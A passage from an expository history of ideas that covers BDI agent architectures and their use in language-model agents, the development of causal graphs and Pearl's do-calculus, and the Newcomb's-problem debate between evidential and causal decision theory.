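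1. Generate options. The program looks through a library of plans that programmers wrote in advance. Each has a trigger, a condition and a body. Two plans have the trigger "deliver a parcel". One requires a full battery, and its body is "collect the parcel, get to the room, hand it over". The other requires a low battery, and its body is "ask a colleague to take it".
2. Deliberate. Only the first plan's condition is true, so the program selects it. If both had qualified, it would have used a selection rule.
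3. Update the intentions. The program adds the plan to its stack of unfinished business.
4. Act. It carries out one step, collecting the parcel.
5. Read new events. A message arrives that the lift has broken down.
6. Clean up. The program drops any intention that it has fulfilled or that it believes has become impossible. The delivery is neither, so it stays.

On a later cycle the robot reaches the subgoal "get to the room" and looks for a plan to achieve it. It now believes that the lift is broken, so it chooses the ramp. If the program had worked out the whole route at the start, it would have had to begin again. This is Bratman's point about partial plans, and a programmer can use it without a view on what intentions are.

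### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

Bratman and his co-authors had argued that agents should be bold in some situations and cautious in others, but they hadn't measured the effects of either. Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world, the Tileworld, for such measurements, and in 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version to compare boldness and caution. In it, an agent moves around a grid with obstacles and scores points by reaching holes, which appear and disappear at random. Kinny and Georgeff measured the share of the available points that the agent won as they varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took and how often the agent reconsidered its plans.

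A bold agent carried out its whole plan before making another, while a cautious one planned again after every step. Suppose a step takes one tick, planning takes four, and the hole is ten steps away. The bold agent arrives after 14 ticks and the cautious one after 50, by which time the hole may have disappeared. But if planning takes almost no time, the cautious agent arrives almost as soon and is quicker to notice that a hole has disappeared or that a better one has opened nearby.

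In the experiment, bold agents did better when planning was slow or the world changed slowly, and cautious ones did better when planning was quick and the world changed fast. Bold agents did better still when they reacted to particular events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for. Rao and Georgeff cite the experiment as showing that an agent can strike a good balance by limiting how often it reconsiders, provided that it can recognise significant changes instantly. That is a demanding condition outside a grid, because an agent often has to think hard to tell which changes matter.

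Bratman came to suspect that philosophers and engineers need different theories of when to reconsider an intention. One could judge a habit of reconsidering by its long-run results, and then judge each decision only by whether it comes from a good habit. Bratman favoured a restricted version of this approach for people, who can reflect on what they are doing, but conjectured that the unrestricted version might suit the design of an artificial planner.

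### Airports, shuttles and AgentSpeak

The loop is based on the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Georgeff and Amy Lansky built at SRI in the mid-1980s. According to Creel, PRS was first used to detect faults on NASA's space shuttle. Rao and Georgeff list further uses of PRS and its successor, dMARS, in managing telephone networks, modelling business processes and simulating air combat. In the air-combat simulator, plans replaced rules written in Fortran, and the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day.

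Their main example is OASIS, which worked out the landing order of aircraft and in 1995 was being tested at Sydney airport on live radar data. It ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once, one for each arriving aircraft and others for jobs such as modelling the wind. The agent in charge of the order was single-minded, meaning that it kept to a sequence until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. Under textbook decision theory, every change in the wind would have been a reason to recalculate the whole sequence. These are the developers' own reports, and a trial alongside the existing system is weaker evidence than controllers relying on OASIS would be. But the shuttle, telephone and combat systems show that the method worked on varied problems.

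None of these programs reasoned in the logic of intention. Rao and Georgeff wrote that the theories and the systems had developed "in parallel with little or no connection between them". Proofs in their logic could take an unlimited amount of time, which made it unsuitable for landing aircraft. The logic also assumed logical omniscience, meaning that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. So the working system stored only simple facts about the present, with no "if" or "or", and used the library of ready-made plans instead of reasoning about means. Its intentions were stacks of half-finished plans, much like the stack of unfinished procedures that a programming language keeps.

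In 1996 Rao tried to close the gap between the formal models and the running systems by starting from the systems. He reduced them to a small programming language, AgentSpeak(L), with exact rules for how a program gets from one state to the next. An agent's intentions are whatever is on its stacks. *Engineering AgentSpeak(L)* found omissions in Rao's account and reported that a gap remained, but programmers have since built reliable interpreters for versions of the language, the best known of which is Jason. Researchers are still extending this family of languages, as in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026).

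Engineers took from Bratman the functional role of intention, in which an agent commits to a partial plan, fills it in later, and doesn't keep reopening it. They mostly did without the formal definitions, with teamwork the main exception. Cohen and Levesque extended their definition to joint intentions, under which a team member who discovers that the shared goal is achieved or impossible must tell the others before giving up on it. Creel traces to this theory an industrial system by Nicholas Jennings and STEAM, Milind Tambe's software for teams of agents. Creel also argues, reasonably, that such uses show the definition works as a design specification even if Singh is right about its logic.

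The link to philosophy is easy to document. The philosopher Bratman helped write the 1988 paper on the architecture, and its acknowledgments list Cohen, Georgeff and Lansky as members of the same research project at Stanford. It is less clear that the programs depended on Bratman's work. PRS was already running when his book came out, and plan libraries and stacks were familiar tools. The question is still open, but his most important contribution was probably an argument for why a program should stick to its plans at all, which neither decision theory nor the planning software of the time supplied.

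### Agents built on language models

Most current software agents are language models that call tools in a loop, and their developers have made only patchy use of this work. *astra-langchain4j* (2026), which adds language models to a BDI programming language, cites a survey that found little work of this kind. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes two attempts, NatBDI and ChatBDI. NatBDI keeps the old cycle but writes beliefs and plans in English, and uses a language model to decide whether a plan's condition follows from the beliefs. ChatBDI puts a language model between human users and agents written in Jason. *Proactive AI* (2026) directly cites Bratman as well as Cohen and Levesque, and treats a chatbot's planned messages as commitments that the chatbot can revise in response to events.

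Others would keep the commitments outside the model. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that the language model only propose plans, while ordinary software with explicit rules decides which to adopt and when to reconsider. An experiment by Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, supports this kind of division. If a user changes her mind halfway through a task, the agent has to decide which stored results to keep, patch or discard. Language models were unreliable when they had to decide this for each result separately. When they only had to classify the user's change once, and a fixed program worked out the consequences, all three models tested matched the best possible policy, at 43% lower cost than starting again. Ghose Chowdhury also models the user's change of mind as a belief revision, with AGM-style postulates, and proves that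 no policy that handles each result in isolation can be both safe and as low in cost as possible.

Researchers have also returned to the question of how often an agent should reconsider its plans. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter model play a game similar to Minecraft, making a new plan every step, every two steps, every four and so on, or never. An intermediate frequency beat both extremes, much as in the Tileworld. But the game pauses while the model plans, so lost time can't explain why constant planning did badly. Paglieri and colleagues blame instability, because a model that keeps changing its plan goes back and forth between goals. This would be a reason for stable intentions even in an agent with plenty of time.

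Language models are also bad at the last step of the old cycle, dropping intentions that have become impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 50 planning tasks, ten of which had no solution, and checked every action against a hidden formal description of the task. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it could submit a complete plan, but at most 40% when the agent had to act step by step. The models recognised an impossible task in fewer than 10% of attempts. At least one of the four was a small, older model, so the strongest current models may do better. A BDI program might not have done better, since it drops an impossible intention only if its programmers have given it a way to detect that the intention is impossible.

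## Causal graphs, since 1956

An agent that makes plans has to predict what its actions will change, and correlations are a poor guide to that. A falling barometer reliably predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down won't start one. Philosophers tried for a long time to explain the difference by defining "cause" in clearer terms, but the methods scientists now use owe a good deal to a few philosophers who stopped looking for such a definition.

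### Attempts at a definition

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach wanted to explain why time has a direction. In *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, three years after his death, he proposed the common cause principle. If $A$ and $B$ happen together more often than chance would suggest, and neither causes the other, then they have a common cause $C$ that makes each of them more likely and leaves them conditionally independent:

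$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid C) = P(A \mid C)\,P(B \mid C)$$

The same equation holds when $C$ doesn't happen. The two plug-in clocks fit this pattern, with the power cut as their common cause. Reichenbach said that in such cases the cause "screens off" its effects from each other.

In 1970 Patrick Suppes defined causation in similar terms. An event $A$ is a prima facie cause of $B$ if it happens before $B$ and raises the probability of $B$. It is a genuine cause if it also meets a second condition, that no earlier event screens it off from $B$. A falling barometer is a prima facie cause of a storm but not a genuine one, because an earlier drop in air pressure screens it off from the storm.

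David Lewis's 1973 theory used possible worlds instead. In the simplest case, $A$ caused $B$ if both happened and, in the worlds most like ours where $A$ didn't happen, $B$ didn't happen either.

The philosopher Richard Scheines, in *Computation and Causation*, argues that these theories all fail as reductive definitions, which analyse a concept entirely in terms of supposedly clearer ones. He sees no reason to think probability is less mysterious than causation, and Suppes's theory requires checking every earlier event, which nobody could do. A cause's effects can also cancel out. Suppose a higher tax rate brings in €5 million directly but slows the economy enough to lose €5 million. Tax rates and revenue would then be independent, so Suppes would have to conclude that the rate has no effect on revenue, even though it affects revenue in two ways.

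Scheines objects to Lewis's account on the grounds that people judge which worlds are most like ours from what they already believe about causes. This objection isn't decisive, because Lewis later tried to explain similarity in terms of laws and matching facts, without mentioning causes. But Scheines thinks Lewis also fails to explain why causes don't depend on their effects.

Scheines prefers a fourth account, in which $A$ causes $B$ if setting $A$ to different values makes a difference to $B$. This gets the direction right, since turning up the heating changes the thermometer reading but changing the reading doesn't heat the room. It fails as a reductive definition, because setting something means causing it to have a value. Scheines calls his own survey "far too facile", and he belongs to the group that benefited from giving up the search for a reductive definition. Still, no such definition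 has won general acceptance.

### Equations for guinea pigs and governments

Other people had been doing calculations about causes without asking what a cause is. Around 1920 the American geneticist Sewall Wright drew diagrams with arrows from heredity and environment to the coat patterns of guinea pigs, and put a number on each arrow for the strength of the effect. If $X$ affects $Y$ with strength 0.8 and $Y$ affects $Z$ with strength 0.5, and nothing else connects them, the correlation between $X$ and $Z$ is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. Critics accused Wright of extracting causation from correlation. He replied that he had drawn his conclusions from correlations combined with causal assumptions. In the interview *Causal Inference*, Pearl (2022) calls this the philosophy that rules the field today.

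Herbert Simon and Hubert Blalock later noticed that such diagrams have testable consequences. In the chain from $X$ through $Y$ to $Z$, the correlation of $X$ with $Z$ must equal the product of the correlations of $X$ with $Y$ and $Y$ with $Z$, however strong each link is.

Equations alone can't express causal direction. Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, gives the example of $Y = 2X$ and $Z = Y + 1$, which can be rewritten as $X = Y/2$ and $Y = Z - 1$. The two pairs have the same solutions but predict different results if someone sets $Y$ to 0. If the original pair describes the mechanism, $Y = 2X$ no longer applies, so $Z$ becomes 1 and $X$ doesn't change. If the rewritten pair describes the mechanism, $Y = Z - 1$ no longer applies, so $X$ becomes 0 and $Z$ doesn't change.

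Economists worked out this procedure. In 1943 Trygve Haavelmo changed the equation for national income and left the others alone to predict what would happen if a government held income at a fixed level. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified this to "wiping out" the equation for whatever the policy controls.

Statisticians had a different notation. In 1923 Jerzy Neyman wrote $Y_1$ for a plot's yield with a treatment and $Y_0$ for its yield without it. The effect is $Y_1 - Y_0$, but nobody can observe both yields for the same plot. In 1974 Donald Rubin applied this notation to non-experimental studies. Lewis and Robert Stalnaker were working on the logic of "what would have happened" in the same years, but Pearl told the interviewer Richard Marshall that there was no communication whatsoever between the two communities.

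### An arrow instead of a definition

In 1982 Scheines was a graduate student working with the philosopher Clark Glymour, and the philosophical literature on causation had left him "dazed and confused". He found relief in the models of social scientists, which descended from Wright's diagrams. The two of them studied a pattern that the psychologist Charles Spearman had used to argue for general intelligence. If a single hidden cause explains the correlations among four test scores, then

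$$\rho_{WX}\,\rho_{YZ} = \rho_{WY}\,\rho_{XZ}$$

where $\rho_{WX}$ is the correlation between scores $W$ and $X$. If the hidden cause affects $W$, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ with strengths 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, for example, the left side is $0.72 \times 0.42$ and the right side is $0.63 \times 0.48$. Both are 0.3024.

Glymour and Scheines wanted a general rule for which diagrams imply which equations. Scheines would bring a conjecture, Glymour would produce a counterexample, and they would redo the arithmetic several times and get a different answer each time. Eventually Glymour told Scheines to write a program. Peter Spirtes and Kevin Kelly joined them, and the group settled at Carnegie Mellon University. The software became TETRAD, named after Spearman's groups of four variables.

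A program can compute with causal relations without a definition of causation. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines wrote, "We advocate no definition of causation." They drew an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ whenever $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ relative to the variables in the diagram. They then stated axioms connecting arrows with probabilities, much as geometers state axioms about points and lines without defining them, and asked what data could reveal. The title of the chapter containing the axioms includes the word "explications", Carnap's term for exact replacements of vague concepts.

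There are too many possible diagrams to try them all. If any pair of variables can have an arrow in either direction, both or neither, there are 64 diagrams for three variables and about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ for nine. The group needed a general way to work out what a diagram implies about the data. They found it in 1988 in the work of Judea Pearl, who wasn't really studying causation at the time.

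### Pearl's networks and d-separation

Pearl was trying to store an artificial agent's uncertain beliefs cheaply. His Bayesian networks represent each variable as a point, with arrows into it from its "parents", and need only the probability of each variable given its parents:

$$P(v_1, \ldots, v_n) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid \text{parents of } v_i)$$

In a chain from exposure to infection to symptoms, this takes five numbers instead of seven. The difference grows rapidly with the number of variables, as it did with the thirty clocks.

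A network also implies independencies that nobody wrote down. In the mid-1980s Pearl and his students found a way to read them off the arrows, which they called d-separation. Take any route between two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point. Given what someone already knows, the route is closed if either of these is true:

- It runs through a known variable that is the middle of a chain ($A \rightarrow C \rightarrow B$) or the source of a fork ($A \leftarrow C \rightarrow B$).
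- It runs through a collider, where two arrows meet ($A \rightarrow C \leftarrow B$), and she knows neither the collider nor anything downstream of it.

If every path between two variables is blocked, the variables are d-separated. Pearl and Thomas Verma proved that they are then independent given the observed variables, whatever probabilities the network contains.

Two independent causes can become strongly related once we know about their common effect, which is called a collider. Suppose a car fails to start exactly when its battery is dead or its tank is empty, and each happens independently on 10% of mornings. If the car won't start, the chance of an empty tank rises to about 53%. If the driver then finds that the battery is dead, that chance falls back to 10%.

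Pearl believed he was doing statistics. But people almost always drew these networks with arrows from causes to effects, such as from diseases to symptoms, so what he had proved about them also applied to causal diagrams. Spirtes and his colleagues needed two assumptions to connect his results to causal diagrams.

- Causal Markov condition: given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything else in the diagram except its own effects.
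- Faithfulness: the variables have no independencies beyond those that d-separation implies.

The Markov condition extends Reichenbach's idea of screening off, which the philosopher Wesley Salmon had developed further. The condition can fail if the causal graph leaves out a common cause. The faithfulness assumption rules out coincidences, such as a tax rate that affects an outcome in two ways that cancel exactly.

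### A lecture in Uppsala

Scheines illustrates the difference between seeing and doing with a silly public health policy in which the government hands out soap because people with tar-stained fingers get more lung cancer. The figures below are invented.

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 30% | 70% |
| Have stained fingers | 80% | 5% |
| Get lung cancer | 10% | 1% |

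Among people whose fingers are clean anyway, only 8.3% smoke, so

$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{clean}) = 0.083 \times 0.10 + 0.917 \times 0.01 \approx 1.7\%$$

For people with stained fingers the figure is 8.9%. An official who trusted these numbers would expect soap to save many lives. But if everyone scrubs their fingers, smoking no longer affects whether they are clean. To represent this, delete the arrow from smoking to stains and leave the rest of the diagram alone. The share of smokers stays at 30%:

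$$P(\text{cancer} \mid do(\text{clean})) = 0.30 \times 0.10 + 0.70 \times 0.01 = 3.7\%$$

Pearl's symbol $do$ marks an intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer affect it.

Pearl reports that he learned from a philosopher, Spirtes, that performing an intervention amounts to deleting arrows. He realised this after hearing Spirtes lecture in Uppsala, Sweden. Until then, he recalls, he had tried, like generations of statisticians, to understand causation through a single unchanging probability distribution. Dong (2025), in *The Philosophy of Science in CMU and Pearl's Theory of Causality*, identified the occasion as a 1991 congress on logic and the philosophy of science, where Pearl and Spirtes gave papers in the same session on the foundations of the social sciences. Kelly confirmed to Dong in 2022 that the discussions had taken place. The Carnegie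 Mellon group had already published the approach in 1990, and Scheines dates their first clear statement of it to 1989.

Pearl's histories need to be read with some care, because Pearl and Mackenzie (2019), in *Telling and Re-telling History*, openly defend a "whiggish" account, one that judges the past by what it contributed to present knowledge. But in this case Pearl is crediting others, and the documents support him. According to Dong, the 1995 paper that established Pearl's theory credits the group's book with the graphical treatment of interventions.

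Philosophers and computer scientists influenced each other. Spirtes and colleagues acknowledge that Pearl's 1988 book gave them the connection between independence and causal structure that their search methods needed. Dong thinks the two sides noticed different things because of their professions, since uncertain reasoning was a natural subject for a computer scientist and causation was one for philosophers of science.

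It is harder to credit philosophy with the idea itself. Spirtes had turned Strotz and Wold's deleted equations into deleted arrows. The epidemiologist James Robins had derived the same formula for the effects of interventions in 1986, in Neyman's notation and without graphs. Spirtes and colleagues also admit that versions of all their axioms had already appeared, mostly in papers by statisticians. Someone would probably have combined these pieces without the philosophers, though perhaps years later, since most statisticians at the time avoided the word "cause". (Philosophers of science gave Pearl their Lakatos Award in 2001, a decade before he won the Turing Award.)

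### What four variables can reveal

A correlation between two variables can't by itself show which causes which, or whether something else causes both. Many statisticians concluded that data without experiments never reveal causes. Scheines argues that they were wrong to generalise from the two-variable case, because measuring more variables can make causes easier to identify.

He gives an abstract example with four variables. To make it concrete, suppose a researcher records street noise, evening coffee, hours of sleep and mistakes at work, and finds exactly three independencies. Noise and coffee are independent. Given sleep, noise and mistakes are independent, and so are coffee and mistakes.

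1. Find the direct connections. Noise and sleep stay related whatever else she takes into account, and the same is true of coffee and sleep, and of sleep and mistakes. No other pair needs a direct connection.
2. Look at noise, sleep and coffee. If sleep were the middle of a chain or the source of a fork, noise and coffee would be related. They aren't, so sleep must be a collider, with an arrow coming in from each side. Sleep therefore causes neither noise nor coffee drinking.
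3. Look at noise, sleep and mistakes. If an arrow ran from mistakes into sleep, sleep would be a collider here too, and taking it into account would make noise and mistakes related. It does the opposite, so the arrow runs from sleep to mistakes.
4. Rule out a hidden common cause of sleep and mistakes. It would also send an arrow into sleep, and step 3 excludes that for the same reason.

Given the Markov condition and faithfulness, she can conclude that lack of sleep causes mistakes, without running an experiment or assuming that she has measured everything relevant. She still can't tell whether noise reduces sleep or something unmeasured, such as living in the city centre, affects both.

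TETRAD II automated such reasoning. One of its methods, the PC algorithm, starts by connecting every pair of variables. It deletes the connection between any pair it finds to be independent, testing first without considering other variables, then given one other variable, then given two, and so on. It then looks for colliders and works out which other directions follow. Spirtes and colleagues reported in 1993 that their procedures could handle a hundred or more variables if the connections were sparse and the sample large. In *Introduction to Causal Inference* (2010), Spirtes wanted automated search for fields such as brain imaging and gene expression, where researchers can face tens of thousands of variables.

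### The do-calculus

Pearl mostly worked on a different problem. Suppose a researcher already has the diagram but can't measure everything in it. He wanted a mechanical way to find out whether her data are enough to predict the effect of an intervention. His do-calculus, which he published in 1994 and 1995, consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain $do$. In their simplest forms:

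- Ignore an observation: after an intervention on $X$, drop what she has learned about $Z$ if $Y$ and $Z$ are d-separated in the diagram without the arrows into $X$.
- Swap doing for seeing: replace $P(y \mid do(z))$ with $P(y \mid z)$ if $Y$ and $Z$ are d-separated in the diagram without the arrows out of $Z$.
- Ignore an action: replace $P(y \mid do(z))$ with $P(y)$ if they are d-separated in the diagram without the arrows into $Z$.

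If a researcher can eliminate every $do$, she can estimate what remains from ordinary data. Pearl's favourite illustration is the argument over whether smoking causes lung cancer. The tobacco industry's defenders, among them the statistician Ronald Fisher, suggested that a gene might cause both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer. If nobody can measure the gene, data on smoking and cancer alone can't show whether smoking causes cancer. But suppose that smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs, and that the gene doesn't directly affect tar. Suppose also that half the population smokes, that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar deposits, and that cancer rates are as follows.

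| | Tar | No tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 20% | 10% |
| Non-smokers | 12% | 2% |

1. Nothing distorts the link between smoking and tar, so the swapping rule applies. Making people smoke would give 90% of them tar, and stopping them would leave 10% with it.
2. The link between tar and cancer is distorted, because smokers are likelier to have both the gene and the tar. Averaging over smokers and non-smokers in their shares of the whole population corrects for this. Giving everyone tar would produce a cancer rate of $(20\% + 12\%)/2 = 16\%$, and giving nobody tar would produce 6%.
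3. Combine the two. If everyone smoked, the rate would be $0.9 \times 16\% + 0.1 \times 6\% = 15\%$. If nobody smoked, it would be $0.1 \times 16\% + 0.9 \times 6\% = 7\%$.

In the raw data, 19% of smokers and 3% of non-smokers get cancer. Smoking accounts for half of the 16-point gap and the gene for the other half, although nobody has measured the gene. In practice the assumptions are the weak point, since smoke could also damage the lungs in ways that don't involve tar.

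In 2006 Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved that the rules are complete. If they can't eliminate the $do$, no other method can without assumptions that the diagram doesn't contain. Pearl compares the rules to the tricks for solving integrals, which make an answer easy to check but don't show which trick to try next. Shpitser and Pearl also supplied an algorithm that either finds the answer or reports that there isn't one.

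### Counterfactuals from equations

An intervention concerns what will happen to a population, whereas a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a case that has already turned out differently. Pearl computes counterfactuals from a structural model, which has an equation for each variable and terms for unmeasured background factors. Suppose a student's exam score is 40 points, plus 5 for each hour of study, plus $u$, which stands for everything else about her and averages zero across students. Ann studied for four hours and scored 70, so her $u$ is 10. Keeping $u$ at 10 and changing the hours to six, the model gives the score she would have had as 80.

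1. Use the evidence to work out the background. $70 = 40 + 20 + u$, so $u = 10$.
2. Replace the equation for hours of study with "hours = 6".
3. Solve the new model with the old background. $40 + 30 + 10 = 80$.

Students made to study for six hours would average 70, but Ann would have scored 80. In symbols, $Y_x(u) = Y_{M_x}(u)$, where $M_x$ is the model with the equation for $X$ replaced by $X = x$. Lewis needed a judgement about which possible worlds are most like ours. Here the equations replace that judgement, and a computer can solve them. Joseph Halpern, who had earlier studied common knowledge in networks, published axioms for these counterfactuals. Pearl takes them to show that his framework and Rubin's are logically equivalent, so a theorem in one is a theorem in the other.

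Some philosophers doubt that Pearl should put counterfactuals on a separate level from interventions. Tim Maudlin, reviewing Pearl and Mackenzie's *The Book of Why* (2018) in *Boston Review*, gives the example of someone holding a precious lamp over a stone floor. If she holds on because she foresees that letting go would break it, she must accept afterwards that it would have broken if she had let go. He is right about the lamp, but suppose that in a large trial, half the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and harm the other half. Every future trial would be expected to give the same results either way, but the two possibilities differ on what would have happened to a particular patient, so Pearl's distinction does have some content.

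### What people have done with the graphs

Causal diagrams that researchers draw themselves are the most widely used, above all in epidemiology. A researcher who wants to know whether a drug prevents strokes has to decide which other variables to adjust for. Researchers used to adjust for nearly everything available, which introduces bias when some of those variables are colliders. Pearl's "back-door" criterion, from 1993, uses d-separation to find a set of variables that is safe to adjust for if the diagram is correct, and free software now does this automatically. Peter Tennant and colleagues found 234 health studies from 1999 to 2017 that reported using such diagrams, though only 62% of them showed one. By the grades used here, causal diagrams are a deployed tool, even if many users apply them loosely.

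Automated discovery has a more mixed record. One of its early successes concerned the growth of *Spartina*, a marsh grass, in the Cape Fear estuary in North Carolina. Rick Linthurst had measured 14 properties of the soil in 45 samples, and a regression textbook spent several chapters on what drives the grass's growth before concluding that regression couldn't answer the question. The Carnegie Mellon group's program identified acidity as the only likely direct cause among the 14 properties, which broadly agreed with Linthurst's greenhouse experiments.

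In 2005 Karen Sachs and colleagues applied a related method to 11 signalling molecules in thousands of single human immune cells. Their program drew 17 arrows, 15 of which matched well-established biology, and missed three known ones. They then confirmed one of the less certain arrows in a new experiment. But their data included cells in which they had blocked or stimulated particular molecules, which makes the arrows' directions much easier to find. In 2010 Marloes Maathuis, Markus Kalisch and others used only data from undisturbed yeast cells to predict which gene deletions would have the largest effects. When checked against real deletions, their predictions were clearly better than chance and than those from standard regression methods.

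Later evaluations of causal discovery methods were less favorable. In 2021 Alexander Reisach and colleagues showed that in popular simulated tests, variables further down the causal order tend to vary more, so a program could score well just by sorting variables by their variance. Rescaling the variables removed the advantage of several leading methods. In 2025 Mathieu Chevalley and colleagues published CausalBench, a test on more than 200,000 measurements of single cells in which researchers had switched off particular genes. Many methods performed poorly on data at that scale. Methods that used the information about which genes had been switched off did no better than those that ignored it, although they do better in simulations. A review by Philippe Brouillard and colleagues from around the same time concluded that real applications of causal discovery remain limited, and that researchers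 mostly test it on simple artificial data.

### Objections to the assumptions

Engineers and evolution both produce systems in which effects cancel exactly, which weakens the usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation would be a freak coincidence. A good thermostat makes the heating burn more fuel on cold days to keep the room at 20 degrees, so the indoor temperature is independent of the weather and of the fuel burned, although both affect it. Near-cancellation is also a problem, because with a limited sample a program can't distinguish a very weak dependence from none. In 2013, Caroline Uhler and colleagues proved that near-cancellations are surprisingly common even in networks of moderate size. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, concedes that nobody can test faithfulness from the observed distribution, but considers it milder than the assumptions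 economists routinely make about specific cases.

Maudlin emphasises that, for Pearl, the theorist supplies the causal hypotheses and data can only test them. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan for this is "no causes in, no causes out". Users of discovery programs also put causal assumptions in, but they assume general principles about how causes show up in data, whereas Pearl's typical user assumes particular arrows. In medicine the particular arrows are often easier to defend, because doctors know a lot about which things can't affect which. When the variables are thousands of genes, nobody has that knowledge, but a discovery program's suggestions may still help researchers choose which experiments to try first.

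Some critics also reject the notation. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2019), in *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie*, agrees with the book about separating qualitative from quantitative modelling, but doesn't think that $do$ makes sense as a general construct. A common worry is that $do(\text{lower weight})$ could mean dieting, surgery or illness, which have very different effects on health. Pearl's answer to similar complaints is that the user should then ask about the actual policy, including its side effects. That is a fair answer, but it requires someone to identify those side effects.

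*Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, by the economists James Heckman and Rodrigo Pinto, discusses the limitations of the do-calculus for economic models. Economists often rely on assumptions about the form of an equation, for example that an effect is the same size for everybody. The do-calculus uses only the arrows, so it can fail to identify an effect that an economist could calculate with such an assumption. Its completeness therefore matters less in economics than in epidemiology.

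### Which event was the cause?

None of this settles what caused a particular event, which is what Lewis wanted to know. In a standard puzzle, a traveller sets out across the desert. One enemy has poisoned his water, and a second, who doesn't know this, shoots a hole in the canteen. The traveller dies of thirst. Intuitively, the shooter killed him. But the poison would have killed him if the shooter had stayed at home, so by the simple counterfactual test the shooter didn't cause his death. The poisoner didn't either, since the traveller would still have died of thirst without the poison.

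Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" in the late 1990s that used structural models. He and Halpern published a different one in 2001 and changed it in 2005 after a counterexample, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. Roughly, the 2015 version counts an event as a cause if the outcome would have been different without it, where we may hold some other facts fixed as they actually were. If we hold fixed that the traveller swallowed no poison, he would have survived without the hole, so the shooter caused his death. No choice of actual facts to hold fixed makes his death depend on the poisoning, so the poisoner did not cause it.

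The definition handles this case well, but new problem cases keep turning up. Some pairs of stories have exactly the same equations, yet people still disagree about which of them contains a cause. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock responded by adding a ranking of how normal each event is. These definitions have to match people's verdicts about odd cases, and a new story can always produce a mismatch, whereas a researcher who uses the do-calculus can compare its answer with an experiment.

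Definitions of actual causation have some users. In 2009 a group at IBM built one into a commercial model checker. The trace of a failure can involve hundreds of signals, and the software marks the ones that caused it with red dots. It approximates the causes because finding the exact ones would take too much computation.

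## Newcomb's problem and rival decision theories, since 1969

Causal graphs separate what an action causes from what it is merely evidence for. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about which should guide a rational person's choices. Nozick (1969) started the argument in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* with a puzzle he credited to the physicist William Newcomb.

A player sees two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Someone who is very good at predicting such choices has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take it alone, or left it empty if he expected her to take both.

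| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. If she treats her choice as evidence about the prediction, one box is worth

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

and two boxes are worth

$$0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

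But the million is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing she does now can change that. If she thinks the million is there with probability $q$, taking one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000$, which is $1,000 more whatever $q$ is.

Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but they split almost evenly over which answer was right. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

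### Evidential and causal decision theory

Savage's version of expected utility gives each state of the world one probability, whatever the person does. This gives the wrong result when a student reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore requires the states to be independent of the acts. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is causally independent of the choice, but the choice is strong evidence about the prediction, so people have to decide which kind of independence matters.

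Evidential decision theory, which the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, uses ordinary conditional probabilities:

$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,u(a,s)$$

In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probability of a conditional instead. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978 and called it causal decision theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

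$$U(a) = \sum_s P(a > s)\,u(a,s)$$

Here $a > s$ means "if she were to do $a$, $s$ would be the case". Her choice can't alter a past prediction, so $P(a > s)$ is the same for both choices, and taking both boxes has the higher expected utility. In Pearl's later notation, the causal theorist replaces $P(s \mid a)$ with $P(s \mid do(a))$. Representation theorems don't settle which formula is right. James Joyce proved one in 1999 that supports either, depending on how one interprets its probabilities.

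The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Anyone who walks away with $1 million could have had $1,001,000, and a friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise her to take both boxes whatever he saw. Causal theorists can also accept that someone who expects to meet the predictor should first become the kind of person who takes one box, while maintaining that the act itself is irrational. This concession does little harm to their philosophical position, but it matters a great deal to anyone designing a machine, because designers choose the machine's dispositions.

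### A lesion and a button

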